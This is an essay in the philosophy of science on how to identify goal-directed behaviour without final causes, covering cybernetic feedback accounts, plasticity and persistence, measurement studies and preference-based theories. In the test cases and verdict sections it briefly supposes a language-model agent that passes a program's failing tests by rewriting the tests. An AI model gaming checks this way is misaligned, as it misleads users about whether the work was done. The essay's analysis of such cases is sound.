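# Identifying goal-directed behaviour without final causes: preference, adaptation and the observer's part

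## The problem: speaking of goals without final causes

Behaviour is goal-directed if it tends towards some outcome and adjusts when the route to it changes. A swallow flying south, a rat working for food, a thermostat holding a room at 20 degrees and an AI system repairing a piece of software all seem to fit this description. People explain what each of them does by naming the outcome: the swallow flies south to reach a warmer climate. Philosophers call the explanation of a thing or event by the end it serves teleological, from the Greek *telos*, "end". In its strong form, teleology is the claim that ends are real factors in nature. Physicists gave up the strong form long ago. Biologists, psychologists and engineers still explain things by goals, and it is not obvious what makes these explanations true.

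The trouble starts with timing. The swallow leaves in autumn and arrives weeks later, so if the arrival explains the departure, a later event seems to bring about an earlier one. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation*, *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990)

An essay on the history of the idea recalls that Ernest Nagel, an American philosopher of science, described the belief that future events help to bring themselves about as "a species of superstition". Some goals are also never reached, so reaching them cannot cause the behaviour aimed at them. In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, the philosopher of biology Okasha (2022) gives the example of a salmon that swims towards the stream where it hatched after the stream has dried up.

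The metaphysician Tugby, in *Teleology*, uses unreached goals to answer the most common objection to explanation by ends, that it requires the future to cause the present. A knife is for cutting even if it never cuts anything, and if it never does, no future cutting can have caused its present shape. An explanation by ends must therefore concern, at least in part, how things are now. This reply seems right, but it leaves the harder question of which present or past fact makes it true that the salmon is heading for its stream, if its arrival does not.

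Human goal-directed behaviour seems easy to explain without final causes. A woman who jogs for her health acts on a wish to be healthy and a belief, formed from past experience, that jogging improves health. Both exist before the run. The biologist Ernst Mayr gave a similar explanation for organisms in general, in which an evolved program encodes the endpoint and exists before the process begins. Neither explanation covers a thermostat, which has no wishes or genes.

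Some biologists tried to do without goals and describe only movements. They wrote that a turtle came ashore *and* laid its eggs, never that it came ashore *to* lay them. But some behaviour is hard to predict from movements alone. The theorist Gerd Sommerhoff observed that once a rat has learned its way through a maze to a food box, it will swim to the food if an experimenter floods the maze and drops it at the entrance. We could predict this from knowing that the rat goes to the food, but not from a record of its earlier leg movements. Similarly, engineers who build AI agents can state the task but could not list in advance the steps that will complete it.

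### Three claims about ends

The word "teleology" covers three different claims. The most ambitious is that nature as a whole has ends. In Plato's *Timaeus* a divine craftsman makes the universe after an eternal model of the good, and some later writers supposed that evolution was progressing toward an end. A more modest claim is that organisms have ends, for example that the heart is for pumping blood and the whole animal is organised for survival and reproduction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) attributes a view of this kind to Aristotle, because he placed the end of a living thing's development inside the living thing. The narrowest claim is that a particular agent's behaviour is directed at a particular outcome.

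Darwin's theory gives no support to the idea that evolution aims at anything, but as Okasha points out, one can accept this and still hold that the animals evolution produced behave in goal-directed ways. The purposes of organs also differ from the goals of behaviour. It makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is.

Even a single piece of behaviour can have a goal that differs from its biological function. The philosopher Larry Wright gave the example of freshwater plankton that move up and down in the water each day. Experiments with artificial lamps, he said, show that the plankton move to keep the light around them roughly constant, while the function of the movement is to keep their oxygen supply constant. Okasha doubts the biology, since escape from predators is the likelier benefit, but accepts that a behaviour's goal and function can differ.

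The claim about behaviour is the only one that applies to rats, thermostats and AI agents alike, and it is the one that needs a definition. A homing missile would follow its target just as well if the universe had no purposes of its own.

### Final causes, and a word to replace them

Aristotle held that a full answer to the question "why?" may have to mention four kinds of cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle on Causality* illustrates them with a bronze statue. The bronze is the material cause, and the statue's shape is the formal cause. The efficient cause, the source of the change, is the art of bronze-casting. The final cause, the end for which something happens, is the finished statue. The sculptor makes the mould and pours the metal in order to produce it.

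This scheme does not require the finished statue to act on the metal from the future. The Greek word translated as "cause" is closer to "explanatory factor", and the worry about backward causation arises when a reader mistakes a final cause for an efficient cause that comes after its effect. Aristotle also did not think that every end requires a mind. His example from nature was teeth, which regularly grow sharp at the front, for tearing, and broad at the back, for grinding. An opponent might call this match a coincidence and add that animals with badly placed teeth die. Aristotle replied that coincidence cannot explain why animals' teeth regularly match their needs, but a final cause can.

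Physicists dropped final causes because they made progress without them. Galileo's and Newton's mechanics used only efficient causes and were enormously successful. Bertrand Russell later wrote that nobody could have known beforehand whether science should ask what purpose an event served or what earlier circumstances produced it, but experience showed that only the second question led to knowledge. This record is a good reason to keep purposes out of physics, but it does not prove that talk of a rat's goal is meaningless.

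The matter was less settled in biology. Darwin described a process that regularly produces teeth suited to an animal's needs without any end to guide it, which Aristotle's opponent had lacked. His contemporaries disagreed about whether he had abolished teleology or made it respectable, and the dispute continues. In 1988 Mayr listed the standing objections to teleological notions: they seem to invoke a special life-force, require backward causation, conflict with mechanism, and attribute minds to things that have none.

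The biologist Colin Pittendrigh coined "teleonomy" in 1958 to help his colleagues out of this difficulty. He thought their reluctance about the turtle rested on the mistaken belief that describing a mechanism as end-directed implies that final causes can produce effects. A separate word for end-directed organisation in living things would let biologists recognise and describe it without implying this. Pittendrigh drew on cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines, whose founders had explained purposive behaviour by feedback. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this split the problem in two, with mechanisms explaining how an organism reaches its ends and natural selection explaining why organisms with such mechanisms exist.

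The new word still needed a definition. Mayr wanted to reserve "teleonomic" for processes controlled by a coded program, while the molecular biologist Jacques Monod applied it to any object "endowed with a purpose or project", which relies on the very term that needs explaining. Pittendrigh showed that one can speak of goals without believing in final causes, but he did not settle which systems have goals.

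### Four test cases

Any proposed definition has to give a verdict on particular systems, and four of them between them raise most of the difficulties.

The simplest case is a marble in a bowl. It ends up at the bottom wherever on the side you release it, and it rolls back if you nudge it. It reaches one outcome from many starting points and recovers from disturbance, yet few people would say it is trying to reach the bottom.

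A thermostat also restores a state, the temperature of a room, after a disturbance. It registers the temperature and switches the heating on or off. It has no mind, and a person chose its setting. Its goal may therefore be only derived, meaning that people ascribe the goal to a system only because a designer or user gave it that goal.

The third case is a rat pressing a lever for food. Okasha describes two tests, proposed by the psychologist Anthony Dickinson, of whether the pressing is goal-directed or habitual. In the first, the experimenter conditions the rat so that it no longer values the food. If the rat keeps pressing, the pressing is habit. In the second, the experimenter makes the food depend on a different action and watches whether the rat learns the change. Dickinson argues that rats pass both tests, though Okasha finds the second too demanding as a general requirement. A habitual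 rat and a goal-directed one can move their paws in the same way, and the difference appears only when the food's value or the action that produces it changes.

The last case is a language-model agent. A language model is a program trained to predict text, and a language-model agent is one that acts over many steps, with tools or in a simulated world, to complete a task. Suppose a user asks an agent to repair a program that fails its tests. It reads the code, makes an edit, runs the tests and, when they fail, tries another edit. Unlike the marble and the rat, the agent has instructions that state a goal in plain English. But the instructions do not determine what its behaviour is directed at. An agent that altered the tests instead of the program would also end with every test passed.

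### The working vocabulary

Five terms recur in the attempts at a definition.

- An outcome is a state of affairs that behaviour may or may not bring about, such as the room's being at 20 degrees.
- A policy is a rule, possibly probabilistic, that says what a system does in each situation it observes: "heating on below 19 degrees, off above 21".
- A preference is a ranking of one option above another, as when a rat would rather have sugar water than plain water.
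- A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that higher numbers stand for more preferred ones: 2 for sugar water, 1 for plain water.
- An intervention is a deliberate change to one part of a situation, made to see what else changes, as when someone opens a window in January and watches the thermostat.

A policy describes behaviour without mentioning a goal. An engineer could build the thermostat from its rule alone, without knowing that anyone wanted a warm room. The question is what a goal would add to this description, and what evidence would support attributing one.

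### What a good definition must do

A definition of goal-directed behaviour should either exclude the marble or give a reason for including it. Nagel added conditions meant to exclude such cases. Tugby notes that others prefer to include the marble but rank it at the bottom of a scale, because it returns to its resting place only from within the bowl, whereas a homing missile can still reach its target under a far wider range of changes. But a definition that treated the marble and the rat as equally goal-directed would miss what people want to know when they ask about goals.

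An account of goals must also allow for failure. A missile that a decoy has drawn off course still had the aircraft as its target, and a chemist may spend years searching for an element that does not exist. A goal therefore cannot simply be the outcome a system reaches. Systems also reach outcomes that are not their goals, since every rat eventually dies but does not press the lever in order to die.

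Finally, a definition must rest on something observable, or nobody could tell a true statement about goals from a false one. How strictly to apply this requirement is disputed. Nagel objected to defining goal-directedness by Mayr's programs because observers cannot see the programs, yet reliably judge which processes have goals. He concluded that the definition should mention only behaviour. Okasha answers that Nagel has confused what makes a process goal-directed with how people usually find out. This answer is convincing, because a definition may refer to something inside the system, provided that some experiment could give evidence of whether it is there.

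The last two demands are in tension. When a system never reaches its goal, its behaviour may fit several goals. To say which one it had, a theorist must look beyond what it did to what it would have done in other circumstances, what is going on inside it, or where it came from. The further these are from what anyone can observe, the harder they are to check.

Researchers have tried to meet these demands with five views of what a goal is. The view from cybernetics is that a goal is an outcome towards which a system keeps correcting its course. Economists and decision theorists treat a goal as what a system ranks highest, as shown by its choices among the options open to it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that a system has a goal when an observer can best predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent pursuing that goal. A fourth view requires a cause inside the system, usually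 a representation of the outcome, that an experimenter could alter to change the behaviour. The most restrictive view is that a system has goals of its own only if it has the right history or organisation, which a living thing has but a thermostat lacks.

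## A goal as a pattern of correction: feedback, persistence and plasticity

On the cybernetic view, a thermostat has a goal because it keeps correcting the room's temperature, and such correction is enough. The idea is older than the word "cybernetics". In 1917 the American philosopher R. B. Perry discussed a nearly identical proposal, and his examples included the thermostat and the steam-engine governor, which holds an engine's speed steady.

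According to *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation*, behaviourists treated "purpose" and "intention" as dirty words. The psychologist Edward Tolman was a behaviourist, but he thought that an observer could see purpose in an animal's behaviour without guessing at its thoughts. The mark he proposed was docility, by which he meant a readiness to learn better routes to an outcome. A cat that scratches at every side of a closed box until it hits the latch, and gets out sooner on each later trial, is docile with respect to getting out. This is a stricter test than self-correction. An ordinary thermostat would fail it, because it corrects the temperature in its tenth winter exactly as it did in its first.

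### The 1943 paper

The best-known statement of the cybernetic view is *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), by the physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow. Pickering explains in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, which had to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell could reach it. The project failed, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as action that reduces the gap between the present state and an intended one.

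"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" studies behaviour by relating an object's output to its input, ignoring what the object is made of and how its parts fit together. Output is any change the object produces in its surroundings, and input is any outside event that changes the object. The paper defines behaviour as any change in an object relative to its surroundings. Since this covers almost everything, the paper narrows it down in four steps.

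They start with energy, calling behaviour active if the object itself supplies the energy for it and passive if not. A thrown stone is passive, because all the energy in its flight comes from the throw. They also count a bird's soaring flight as passive, because the energy the bird controls stays outside it, in the air.

Rosenblueth and colleagues call active behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", and purposeless otherwise. A goal is a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation, in time or space, to another object or event. A machine is not purposeful merely because its designer had a purpose. A clock has a use, but its hands are not moving towards any final condition. A gun can hit a target, but its owner can just as well fire it at random. They call machines such as target-seeking torpedoes intrinsically purposeful.

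Purposeful behaviour may or may not involve feedback. Engineers use "feedback" for any return of output as input, including the positive kind in some amplifiers, which adds to the original signal. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" uses the word for negative feedback, in which the remaining error controls what the object does next. A snake striking at a frog does not use this feedback, because the strike is over before a nerve signal could travel from the eye to the brain and on to the muscles. But the snake had to locate the frog before striking, so the paper can also claim that all purposeful behaviour requires signals from the goal at some time.

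Behaviour with feedback may or may not be predictive. An amoeba follows the source it is reacting to, without prediction. A cat chasing a mouse runs to where the mouse is going to be, so it must extrapolate one path, which is a first-order prediction. A person throwing a stone at a moving target makes a second-order prediction, because they must foresee the paths of both the target and the stone. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" suggests that the nervous system of a rat or a dog probably cannot manage predictions of the third or fourth order.

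Feedback can also make errors grow. Suppose a machine measures how many degrees it is off target and turns back by *k* times that error. Each new error is then (1 − *k*) times the last one. If the machine starts 8 degrees off and *k* is 0.5, the errors run 8, 4, 2, 1. If *k* is 2.5, they run 8, −12, 18, −27, and the machine swings further past the target each time. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a light-seeking machine with this fault and compare it to patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps to coordinate movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. This likeness led them to suggest that the cerebellum's main function is to control feedback in purposeful movement, so their classification had some scientific use, whatever its merits as a definition.

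Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow reserved "teleological" for behaviour controlled by negative feedback. A torpedo turns because of the error it registers at that moment, so teleology in this sense does not require a later event to cause an earlier one. It is also compatible with determinism.

### Who does the interpreting?

The definition of purpose depends on the words "may be interpreted", and an interpretation needs an interpreter. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" admits that its definition is vague and "operationally largely meaningless", but defends the concept by pointing to voluntary action, where it treats purpose as a physiological fact. When you lift a glass of water to your mouth, you select the purpose, and the right muscles contract without separate commands. An experimenter who stimulates the motor cortex can make the same muscles contract but does not set off a purpose.

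This may well be true of people, but it is a claim about what goes on inside them, and the paper sets aside an object's internal workings from the start. It also doesn't help identify goal-directed behaviour in torpedoes.

Identifying a goal through feedback still requires an interpreter. Rosenblueth and colleagues define the error as the difference between the object's present state and "the final state interpreted as the purpose", so someone has to choose the final state before engineers can measure the error. The choice seems obvious for a thermostat, which has a number on its dial, but it may not be for an unfamiliar animal.

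### The exchange of 1950

The philosopher Richard Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, objected to nearly every definition in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*. He noted that if behaviour is any change relative to the surroundings, a still object "behaves" whenever the things around it move. The paper he was criticising also defined a goal as a "correlation" with another object or event without explaining the word, and Taylor took it to mean only that two things stand in some mutual relationship. On that reading, if a runaway car crosses a field and stops against a tree, the tree counts as its goal because the car has reached a definite spatial relation to it, even though the car was not heading for the tree. Taylor also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate object without tacitly bringing in human purposes.

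Rosenblueth and Wiener replied the same year. Tugby (2024) reports in *The property of goal-directedness* that they separated a machine's goal from its maker's using the case of a weapon whose behaviour is directed at killing innocent people, although its designer never intended this. The chapter *The Engineering of Purpose* opens by quoting another of their cases, in which a car follows a man along a road in order to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to an analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sense organs and controls guided it instead of a human driver.

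Whether a person or a machine steers the car would make very little difference to predicting its path. If the man runs to the left, the car turns left in both cases. But Rosenblueth and Wiener tell the reader the car's purpose when they describe the case, and Taylor thought an observer could not learn this from the behaviour alone. A driver who wanted only to frighten the man, and planned to brake at the last moment, would steer the same way until then.

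Taylor answered that the reply had removed some of his difficulties but not the fundamental ones. Rosenblueth and Wiener had complained that he offered no account of his own, so he supplied one in terms of desire and belief. He used "belief" broadly enough that a man whose chair collapses under him believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about the chair. This account can explain why the driver's goal is to frighten and not to kill, but it leaves out the mechanical car unless we say that the car also has beliefs and desires. Rosenblueth and Wiener wanted a definition that applies equally to machines and organisms, while Taylor wanted one that explains what makes one of a process's outcomes its goal.

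### Goals that do not exist

*Operationalizing Goal Directedness* (Lee and McShea, 2020) recounts the philosopher Israel Scheffler's objection to the feedback account. People have spent years looking for the Holy Grail and the philosopher's stone. These searches are clearly goal-directed, but an object that does not exist cannot send signals to correct the searcher's course.

A defender of feedback can partly answer this objection by pointing out that a thermostat does not receive a signal from its goal either. It compares the room's temperature with a setting, and a knight could similarly compare each cup he finds with his idea of the Grail. But this answer locates the goal in something inside the system, which the 1943 paper was meant to avoid.

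R. B. Braithwaite, Gerd Sommerhoff and Ernest Nagel still looked to patterns of behaviour but no longer relied on signals from the goal. Braithwaite emphasised plasticity and Nagel added conditions on how a system's parts interact, but most versions of their accounts include both plasticity and persistence. Behaviour is plastic with respect to an outcome if the system can reach that outcome from different starting points or by different routes. It is persistent if, within limits, the system makes up for disturbances that would otherwise have prevented the outcome. A falcon shows plasticity when it makes for its prey from any corner of a field, and persistence when it changes its flight because the prey moves or a tree is in the way.

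Nagel's main example was the water content of a mammal's blood, which stays at about 90 per cent. In his simplified version, the kidneys take water out of the blood and the muscles release water into it. If the animal drinks or sweats, both rates change until the level returns to normal.

These definitions refer to outcomes, disturbances and compensating changes, but not to purposes. If they work, goals are an ordinary part of the physical world and need no special kind of cause. The definitions also make goal-directedness depend on how a system works now rather than on its origin, so a homing device that came together by accident would still count as goal-directed.

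### Behaviour that never succeeds

As they stand, though, plasticity and persistence describe success. We learn that falcons pursue prey by watching them catch it under varied conditions. It is unclear how the two criteria apply to a system that never succeeds, such as the light-seeking machine that swings past its target every time.

If the behaviour no longer has to reach its outcome, success can't identify the goal, and the same behaviour can fit several goals. This is Scheffler's other difficulty. When a cat crouches in front of a mousehole and nothing comes out, the crouching is consistent with the goal of catching a mouse but, as far as anyone can see, also with the goal of catching a bird.

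An obvious repair, which the philosopher Andrew Woodfield discussed in 1976, is to ask what would have happened in other circumstances. The cat's goal is to catch a mouse if, had one appeared, the cat would have caught it by persistent means. Tugby agrees that this is the best option for anyone who wants to define goals by behaviour, but he doubts it can succeed. Suppose the cat has been waiting for a mouse, but its owner is ready to bring out some salmon just as one appears. The cat would then lose interest in the mouse. We could exclude this case by requiring that the cat's psychology stay the same, but that requirement would not exclude every counterexample. A bird of prey might systematically miss its mark and only wound its victims, so that it would always behave as if wounding were its aim. And as Scheffler pointed out, the cat would also have gone for a bowl of cream if one had been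 within reach, yet it was not crouching at a mousehole to get cream.

Tugby objects to adding "provided that no obstacle gets in the way" to the definition, because nobody could list all the possible obstacles. If an obstacle is anything that stops the cat from catching the mouse, the definition becomes the trivial claim that the cat would catch the mouse unless something stopped it.

Tugby suggests that philosophers consider treating goal-directedness as a real property of certain systems, which explains what they would do but does not reduce to it. He does not claim to have shown that every reduction must fail. His cases are also a weaker objection to using facts about what a system would do as evidence of goal-directedness than to using them to define it. An experimenter can plug the mousehole and see whether the cat leaves. The cat would have a reason to go if it was waiting for a mouse,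 but not if it was resting in a favourite spot.

### The marble and the thermostat

The theory also seems to find goals where there are none. The marble in a bowl is both plastic and persistent with respect to resting at the bottom. Nagel conceded that the same is true of nearly every process that restores an equilibrium, and thought a concept covering all of them would be superfluous. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, adds that a theory that counted them all as goal-directed would give faulty systems the wrong goals, since a faulty regulator may maintain the wrong state just as persistently.

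Nagel therefore added the requirement that the variables be independent. Within limits, the value of one variable at a given moment must be compatible with any value of the others at that moment. For example, the state of what disturbs the system must not, within those limits, determine the state of what corrects it at the same moment.

If the marble is pushed up the side of the bowl to a place where the surface slopes at an angle *θ*, gravity pulls it back along the surface with a force of *mg* sin *θ*, where *m* is its mass and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. In a given bowl, the marble's position fixes the slope, and the slope fixes the restoring force. The thermostat looks different, because no law of nature makes a boiler light when the room is at 15 degrees. The boiler could be on or off at that temperature, and it takes a sensor and some wiring to link the two.

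But a working thermostat does have a sensor and wiring. If the rule is "on below 19 degrees", the boiler is on when the room is at 15 degrees, so the correction depends on the disturbance just as it does for the marble in the bowl. Taken literally, the requirement excludes both the thermostat and the marble.

Nagel revised the requirement in response to criticism from Woodfield, so that the variables had to be independent apart from the balance that the system itself brings about. His example was the Watt governor, whose weighted arms spread as a steam engine speeds up, reducing the supply of steam. If the governor is disconnected from the engine, any speed is compatible with any spread of the arms, so the dependence comes from the way someone has connected the parts.

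Bedau replies that you can do the same to the marble. If you shatter the bowl or slice off its sides, moving the marble no longer produces a force that brings it back. I think this objection to the revised requirement is decisive.

In both cases the correction follows from the laws of nature and the arrangement of parts, and Nagel's test does not distinguish a bowl from a linkage.

Bedau also examines several other versions of the requirement, and finds each of them wanting.

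| Proposed requirement | Bedau's case against it |
| --- | --- |
| At least two independent variables govern the system | A pendulum on a rubber band, whose length varies with the local temperature, passes |
| At least two independent forces restore the system | A pendulum with a steel bob above a magnet passes |
| The restoring forces also work in coordination | The kidneys and muscles fail, because each responds separately to the water in the blood |
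| The causal link from disturbance to correction is not simple and direct | Linked pendulums with a balloon, an electromagnet and a rubber band whose temperature depends on traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge pass |

Bedau concludes that the marble is not goal-directed because its behaviour lacks value, not because the system is too simple. Its return to the bottom of the bowl does nobody any good. Imagine an animal that has a marble and bowl inside it as an organ of balance. The marble moves just as before, but it now belongs to a goal-directed system, and Bedau thinks this is at least partly because its movement benefits the animal. To the objection that the larger system makes the difference, he replies that a complex solar system could contain a marble and bowl without having any goals. This reply is not fully convincing, because the animal uses the marble's position to correct its posture,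 and a solar system would not use it to correct anything. A defender of the cybernetic view can say that the marble now belongs to a goal-directed system because it is used for correction, not because it benefits the animal.

The 1943 paper suggests a simpler way to exclude the marble. Its behaviour is passive, because the energy for its return comes from whoever pushed it up the side. When a thermostat warms a room, the energy comes from fuel, and the temperature only determines when the boiler burns it. The same distinction would exclude an ordinary pendulum. But it also excludes soaring birds, which Rosenblueth and colleagues classed as passive, so an albatross gliding home to its nest would not count as purposeful.

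One could also say that the thermostat has feedback and the marble does not, but this requires a clear concept of feedback. Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of ‘Feedback’*, observed that critics such as Taylor and Scheffler had attacked the 1943 paper's behaviourism and its use of the word "teleological", while both sides accepted the concept of feedback on more or less intuitive grounds. Intuition may not be enough to settle the marble's case. Taylor had paraphrased negative feedback as the case where the effects of an object's behaviour act back on it indirectly and oppose what it is doing. As a marble rolls up the side of a bowl, the slope gets steeper and the force against it grows. Whether this counts as feedback depends on what "indirectly" means.

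Movement alone cannot settle whether a system is goal-directed. An engineer could build a motorised trolley that measures its distance from the centre of a flat floor and drives itself along exactly the path a marble would take in a bowl. The trolley would have a sensor and an error signal, which the marble lacks. A theory that counts the trolley as goal-directed but not the marble therefore has to be based on mechanism as well as behaviour.

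### Measuring persistence and plasticity

The biologists Lee and McShea postponed the search for a definition. They took organisms that most people already agree are goal-directed and measured how persistent and how plastic their behaviour was.

Their measure of persistence is

*P* = (*G*/*N* − *R*) / (1 − *R*)

where *N* is the number of moves an organism makes, *G* is the number that take it closer to the goal, and *R* is the probability that a random move would do so. On an open line, *R* is 0.5. An organism that moves at random should score about 0, and one that always moves towards the goal scores 1.

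Lee and McShea define plasticity as *Q* = 1/*S*. To find *S*, they plot the length of the path to the goal against the starting distance and take the slope of the best-fitting line. An organism that always goes straight to the goal travels one extra unit for each extra unit of starting distance, so *S* and *Q* are both 1. An organism that travels two extra units has a *Q* of 0.5. Nagel's notion of plasticity concerned only whether a system could reach the goal from various starting points. Lee and McShea changed it because even a random walk on a line will eventually reach the goal.

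Lee and McShea first applied the measures to existing recordings of *E. coli* in a narrow channel, where the concentration of a chemical attractant rose steadily towards one end. These bacteria swim straight for a while, then tumble and set off in a random direction, and they swim for longer when the concentration is rising. They noted each bacterium's position every half-second and counted a move as good if it went up the gradient. In one typical stretch of the channel, 13,748 of 26,303 moves (52.3 per cent) were good, which gives a persistence of 0.045. Persistence was around 0.04 along most of the channel. Plasticity was 0.71 for one arbitrary finishing line and 0.50 for another further up the gradient.

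In the other demonstration, one person slid a finger along a grid on a metal plate, 17 units by 9, to find a heat source hidden underneath. He did this 40 times, always starting from the centre, and on average he first felt the heat about four units (10 centimetres) from the source. When he was between one and two units away, 89 of his 136 moves took him closer. Random moves would have taken him closer about 38 per cent of the time, so his persistence there was 0.44. His persistence was significantly lower where he could not feel the heat. His plasticity was only about 0.18, because each extra unit of distance added more than five units to his path.

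Lee and McShea conclude that goal-directedness comes in degrees, and that persistence and plasticity are partly independent components of it. The numbers support the first conclusion, at least for these two measures. The evidence for the second is weaker. The bacteria had low persistence and high plasticity and the man had the reverse, but Lee and McShea warn against comparing the two because the set-ups were so different. Their thought experiment is more persuasive. One person zigzags towards a goal in tiny steps, nearly all of which bring her slightly closer, while another wanders aimlessly most of the time but occasionally makes a long dash straight for it.

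McShea has also proposed a field theory to explain how organisms can be persistent and plastic. In this theory, a goal-directed entity moves within a larger "field" that directs it. For the bacterium the field is the chemical gradient, and for a person groping for a light switch in the dark it is the surface of the wall. Because the field extends well beyond the entity, it can guide the entity from many starting points and redirect it after a disturbance. The man at the metal plate fits this description, since he became more persistent once he could feel the heat. The search for the Grail fits less well, because the Grail does not exist and so has no field around it. McShea offers the theory as an account of how most goal-directed systems work, not as a definition, so an exception or two would not refute it.

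None of this solves the problems of definition, and Lee and McShea do not claim that it does. An experimenter has to decide what the goal is and know where it is before counting good moves. The plasticity figures for the bacteria leave out failures, because they include only the bacteria that reached the finishing line. High scores also do not show that a system has what most people would call a goal. A marble sinking through thick syrup to the bottom of a bowl would make only good moves and take the shortest path the bowl allows. It would score at or near 1 on both measures, far above the bacteria.

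### Verdicts on the four test cases

If a goal requires only plasticity and persistence, the marble has one. Nagel's independence requirement does not exclude the marble. A theorist must either add a condition about energy or mechanism or accept it as a very simple case of goal-directed behaviour.

The thermostat easily meets this criterion, and its goal is the temperature it corrects towards. If the dial reads 20 degrees but a faulty sensor makes the thermostat hold the room at 23, then on this view its goal is 23, regardless of what the manufacturer intended or the owner would like. The weapon in Rosenblueth and Wiener's reply has a goal of its own in the same sense. A device can have such a goal even if a person built it or chose its setting.

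The rat passes as well, though on this view it is less clear what its goal is. If you move the lever, the rat goes to the new place and presses it there. This shows that its behaviour is directed at pressing the lever, but that would also be true of a rat that pressed out of habit. Only a test that changes the food's value, like Dickinson's, could show whether the rat is pressing for the food.

The language-model agent also qualifies, with the number of failing tests as its error signal. That number reaches zero whether the agent repairs the program or rewrites the tests. If we judge the agent's goal by what it corrects towards, its goal is for every test to pass, which is not quite what the user asked for.

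## A goal as a pattern of choice: preference and utility

An experimenter can learn more about whether a rat presses a lever for the food or out of habit by adding a second lever that delivers something else and seeing which one the rat presses. Watching what the rat corrects towards does not settle the question. Economists and decision theorists built a theory on evidence of this kind, in which a system has a goal if its choices fit a ranking of the outcomes open to it, and the goal is the outcome it ranks highest. A ranking gives more information than a single target because it also includes what the system will settle for when it cannot have its first choice.

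### Revealed preference

Many nineteenth-century economists thought of utility as a quantity of satisfaction in a person's mind, which nobody knew how to measure. In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson proposed to do without it and use only what an economist can observe, such as prices and what people buy. If a buyer chooses one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals a preference for the first. Samuelson's main condition, now known as the weak axiom of revealed preference, is that she must not also reveal a preference for the second over the first, so if she ever buys the second, she must have been unable to afford the first at the time.

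Suppose a shop sells apples and pears. On Monday an apple costs 1 coin and a pear costs 2, and a buyer takes one apple and two pears for 5 coins. Two apples and one pear would have cost 4. On Tuesday the prices are swapped. She takes two apples and one pear, again for 5 coins, although Monday's bundle would now have cost 4. Each day she turned down the bundle she bought on the other day, even though it was cheaper.

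If she always prefers more fruit, she cannot simply be indifferent between the two bundles. On Monday her 5 coins would also have bought three apples and one pear. She chose one apple and two pears instead, so she must rank that bundle above two apples and one pear. On Tuesday she could have had one apple and three pears, and the same reasoning gives the opposite ranking, so no single ranking fits both days.

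The buyer may still have a goal. On both days she bought more of whichever fruit was more expensive. If she wanted to impress her guests with expensive fruit, her purchases make sense, and they violate the axiom only because each bundle is described by the fruit in it. The main difficulty for this view is how to describe the options.

The weak axiom compares only two bundles at a time, so it can fail to rule out a loop in which someone picks A over B, B over C and C over A. In 1950 the economist Hendrik Houthakker extended the condition to chains of any length. A buyer whose purchases contain no loop of any length behaves as if she were maximising a utility function.

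### Preferences over gambles

A ranking gives the order of outcomes but not the distances between them. If a rat's utilities are 2 for sugar water and 1 for plain water, they could just as well be 100 and 1. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944, with the proof added in 1947) that choices between gambles can pin the numbers down further. A gamble here is any list of outcomes with a probability for each. In their modern form, the axioms are:

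- Completeness: given any two gambles, the chooser prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble that gives A with some probability, and otherwise C, to one that gives B with the same probability and otherwise C.

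The theorem is that a chooser satisfies these axioms if and only if there is a utility function *u* such that the chooser always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The expected utility of a gamble is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome. The choices determine *u* except for its zero point and unit, which are arbitrary, as in a temperature scale.

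We can assign the rat a utility of 0 for getting nothing and 1 for sugar water. If the rat is indifferent between plain water for certain and a 60 per cent chance of sugar water, then plain water has a utility of 0.6. We can now predict a choice we have not seen. The rat should prefer a 50 per cent chance of plain water, which has an expected utility of 0.3, to a 25 per cent chance of sugar water, which has an expected utility of 0.25.

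This makes the utility function a compact description. Ten outcomes form 45 pairs and infinitely many gambles, but ten numbers are enough to predict every choice among them.

The theorem does not specify what goes on inside the chooser. The rat need not multiply anything or have anything in its brain that corresponds to 0.6. A machine that looked up each answer in a table would also satisfy the axioms if the answers had the right pattern. The theorist assigns sugar water a higher utility because the rat prefers it, not the other way round. The axioms also place no limit on what a chooser may want, so someone who cared only about counting blades of grass could satisfy them.

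People often break these axioms. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices. In the first, you can have 1 million for certain, or a 10 per cent chance of 5 million, an 89 per cent chance of 1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many people take the certain million. In the second, you can have an 11 per cent chance of 1 million or a 10 per cent chance of 5 million, and many of the same people take the 5 million gamble. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice implies that 0.11 × *u*(1 million) is greater than 0.10 × *u*(5 million), and the second implies that it is smaller. These people still plainly have goals, including getting more money, so having a goal cannot require satisfying the axioms exactly.

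### Choosing means and choosing ends

In *On Purposeful Systems* (1972), the management scientist Russell Ackoff and the psychologist Fred Emery tried to define purpose in terms of choice. They attributed the lapse in debate about such terms to "scholarly collusion in agreeing not to raise embarrassing questions" (quoted in Simon 1976, *A Cybernetic Analysis of Goal-Directedness*). According to the publisher, Routledge, the book starts from the concepts of traditional mechanism and derives function, choice, goal-seeking and purposefulness from them in turn.

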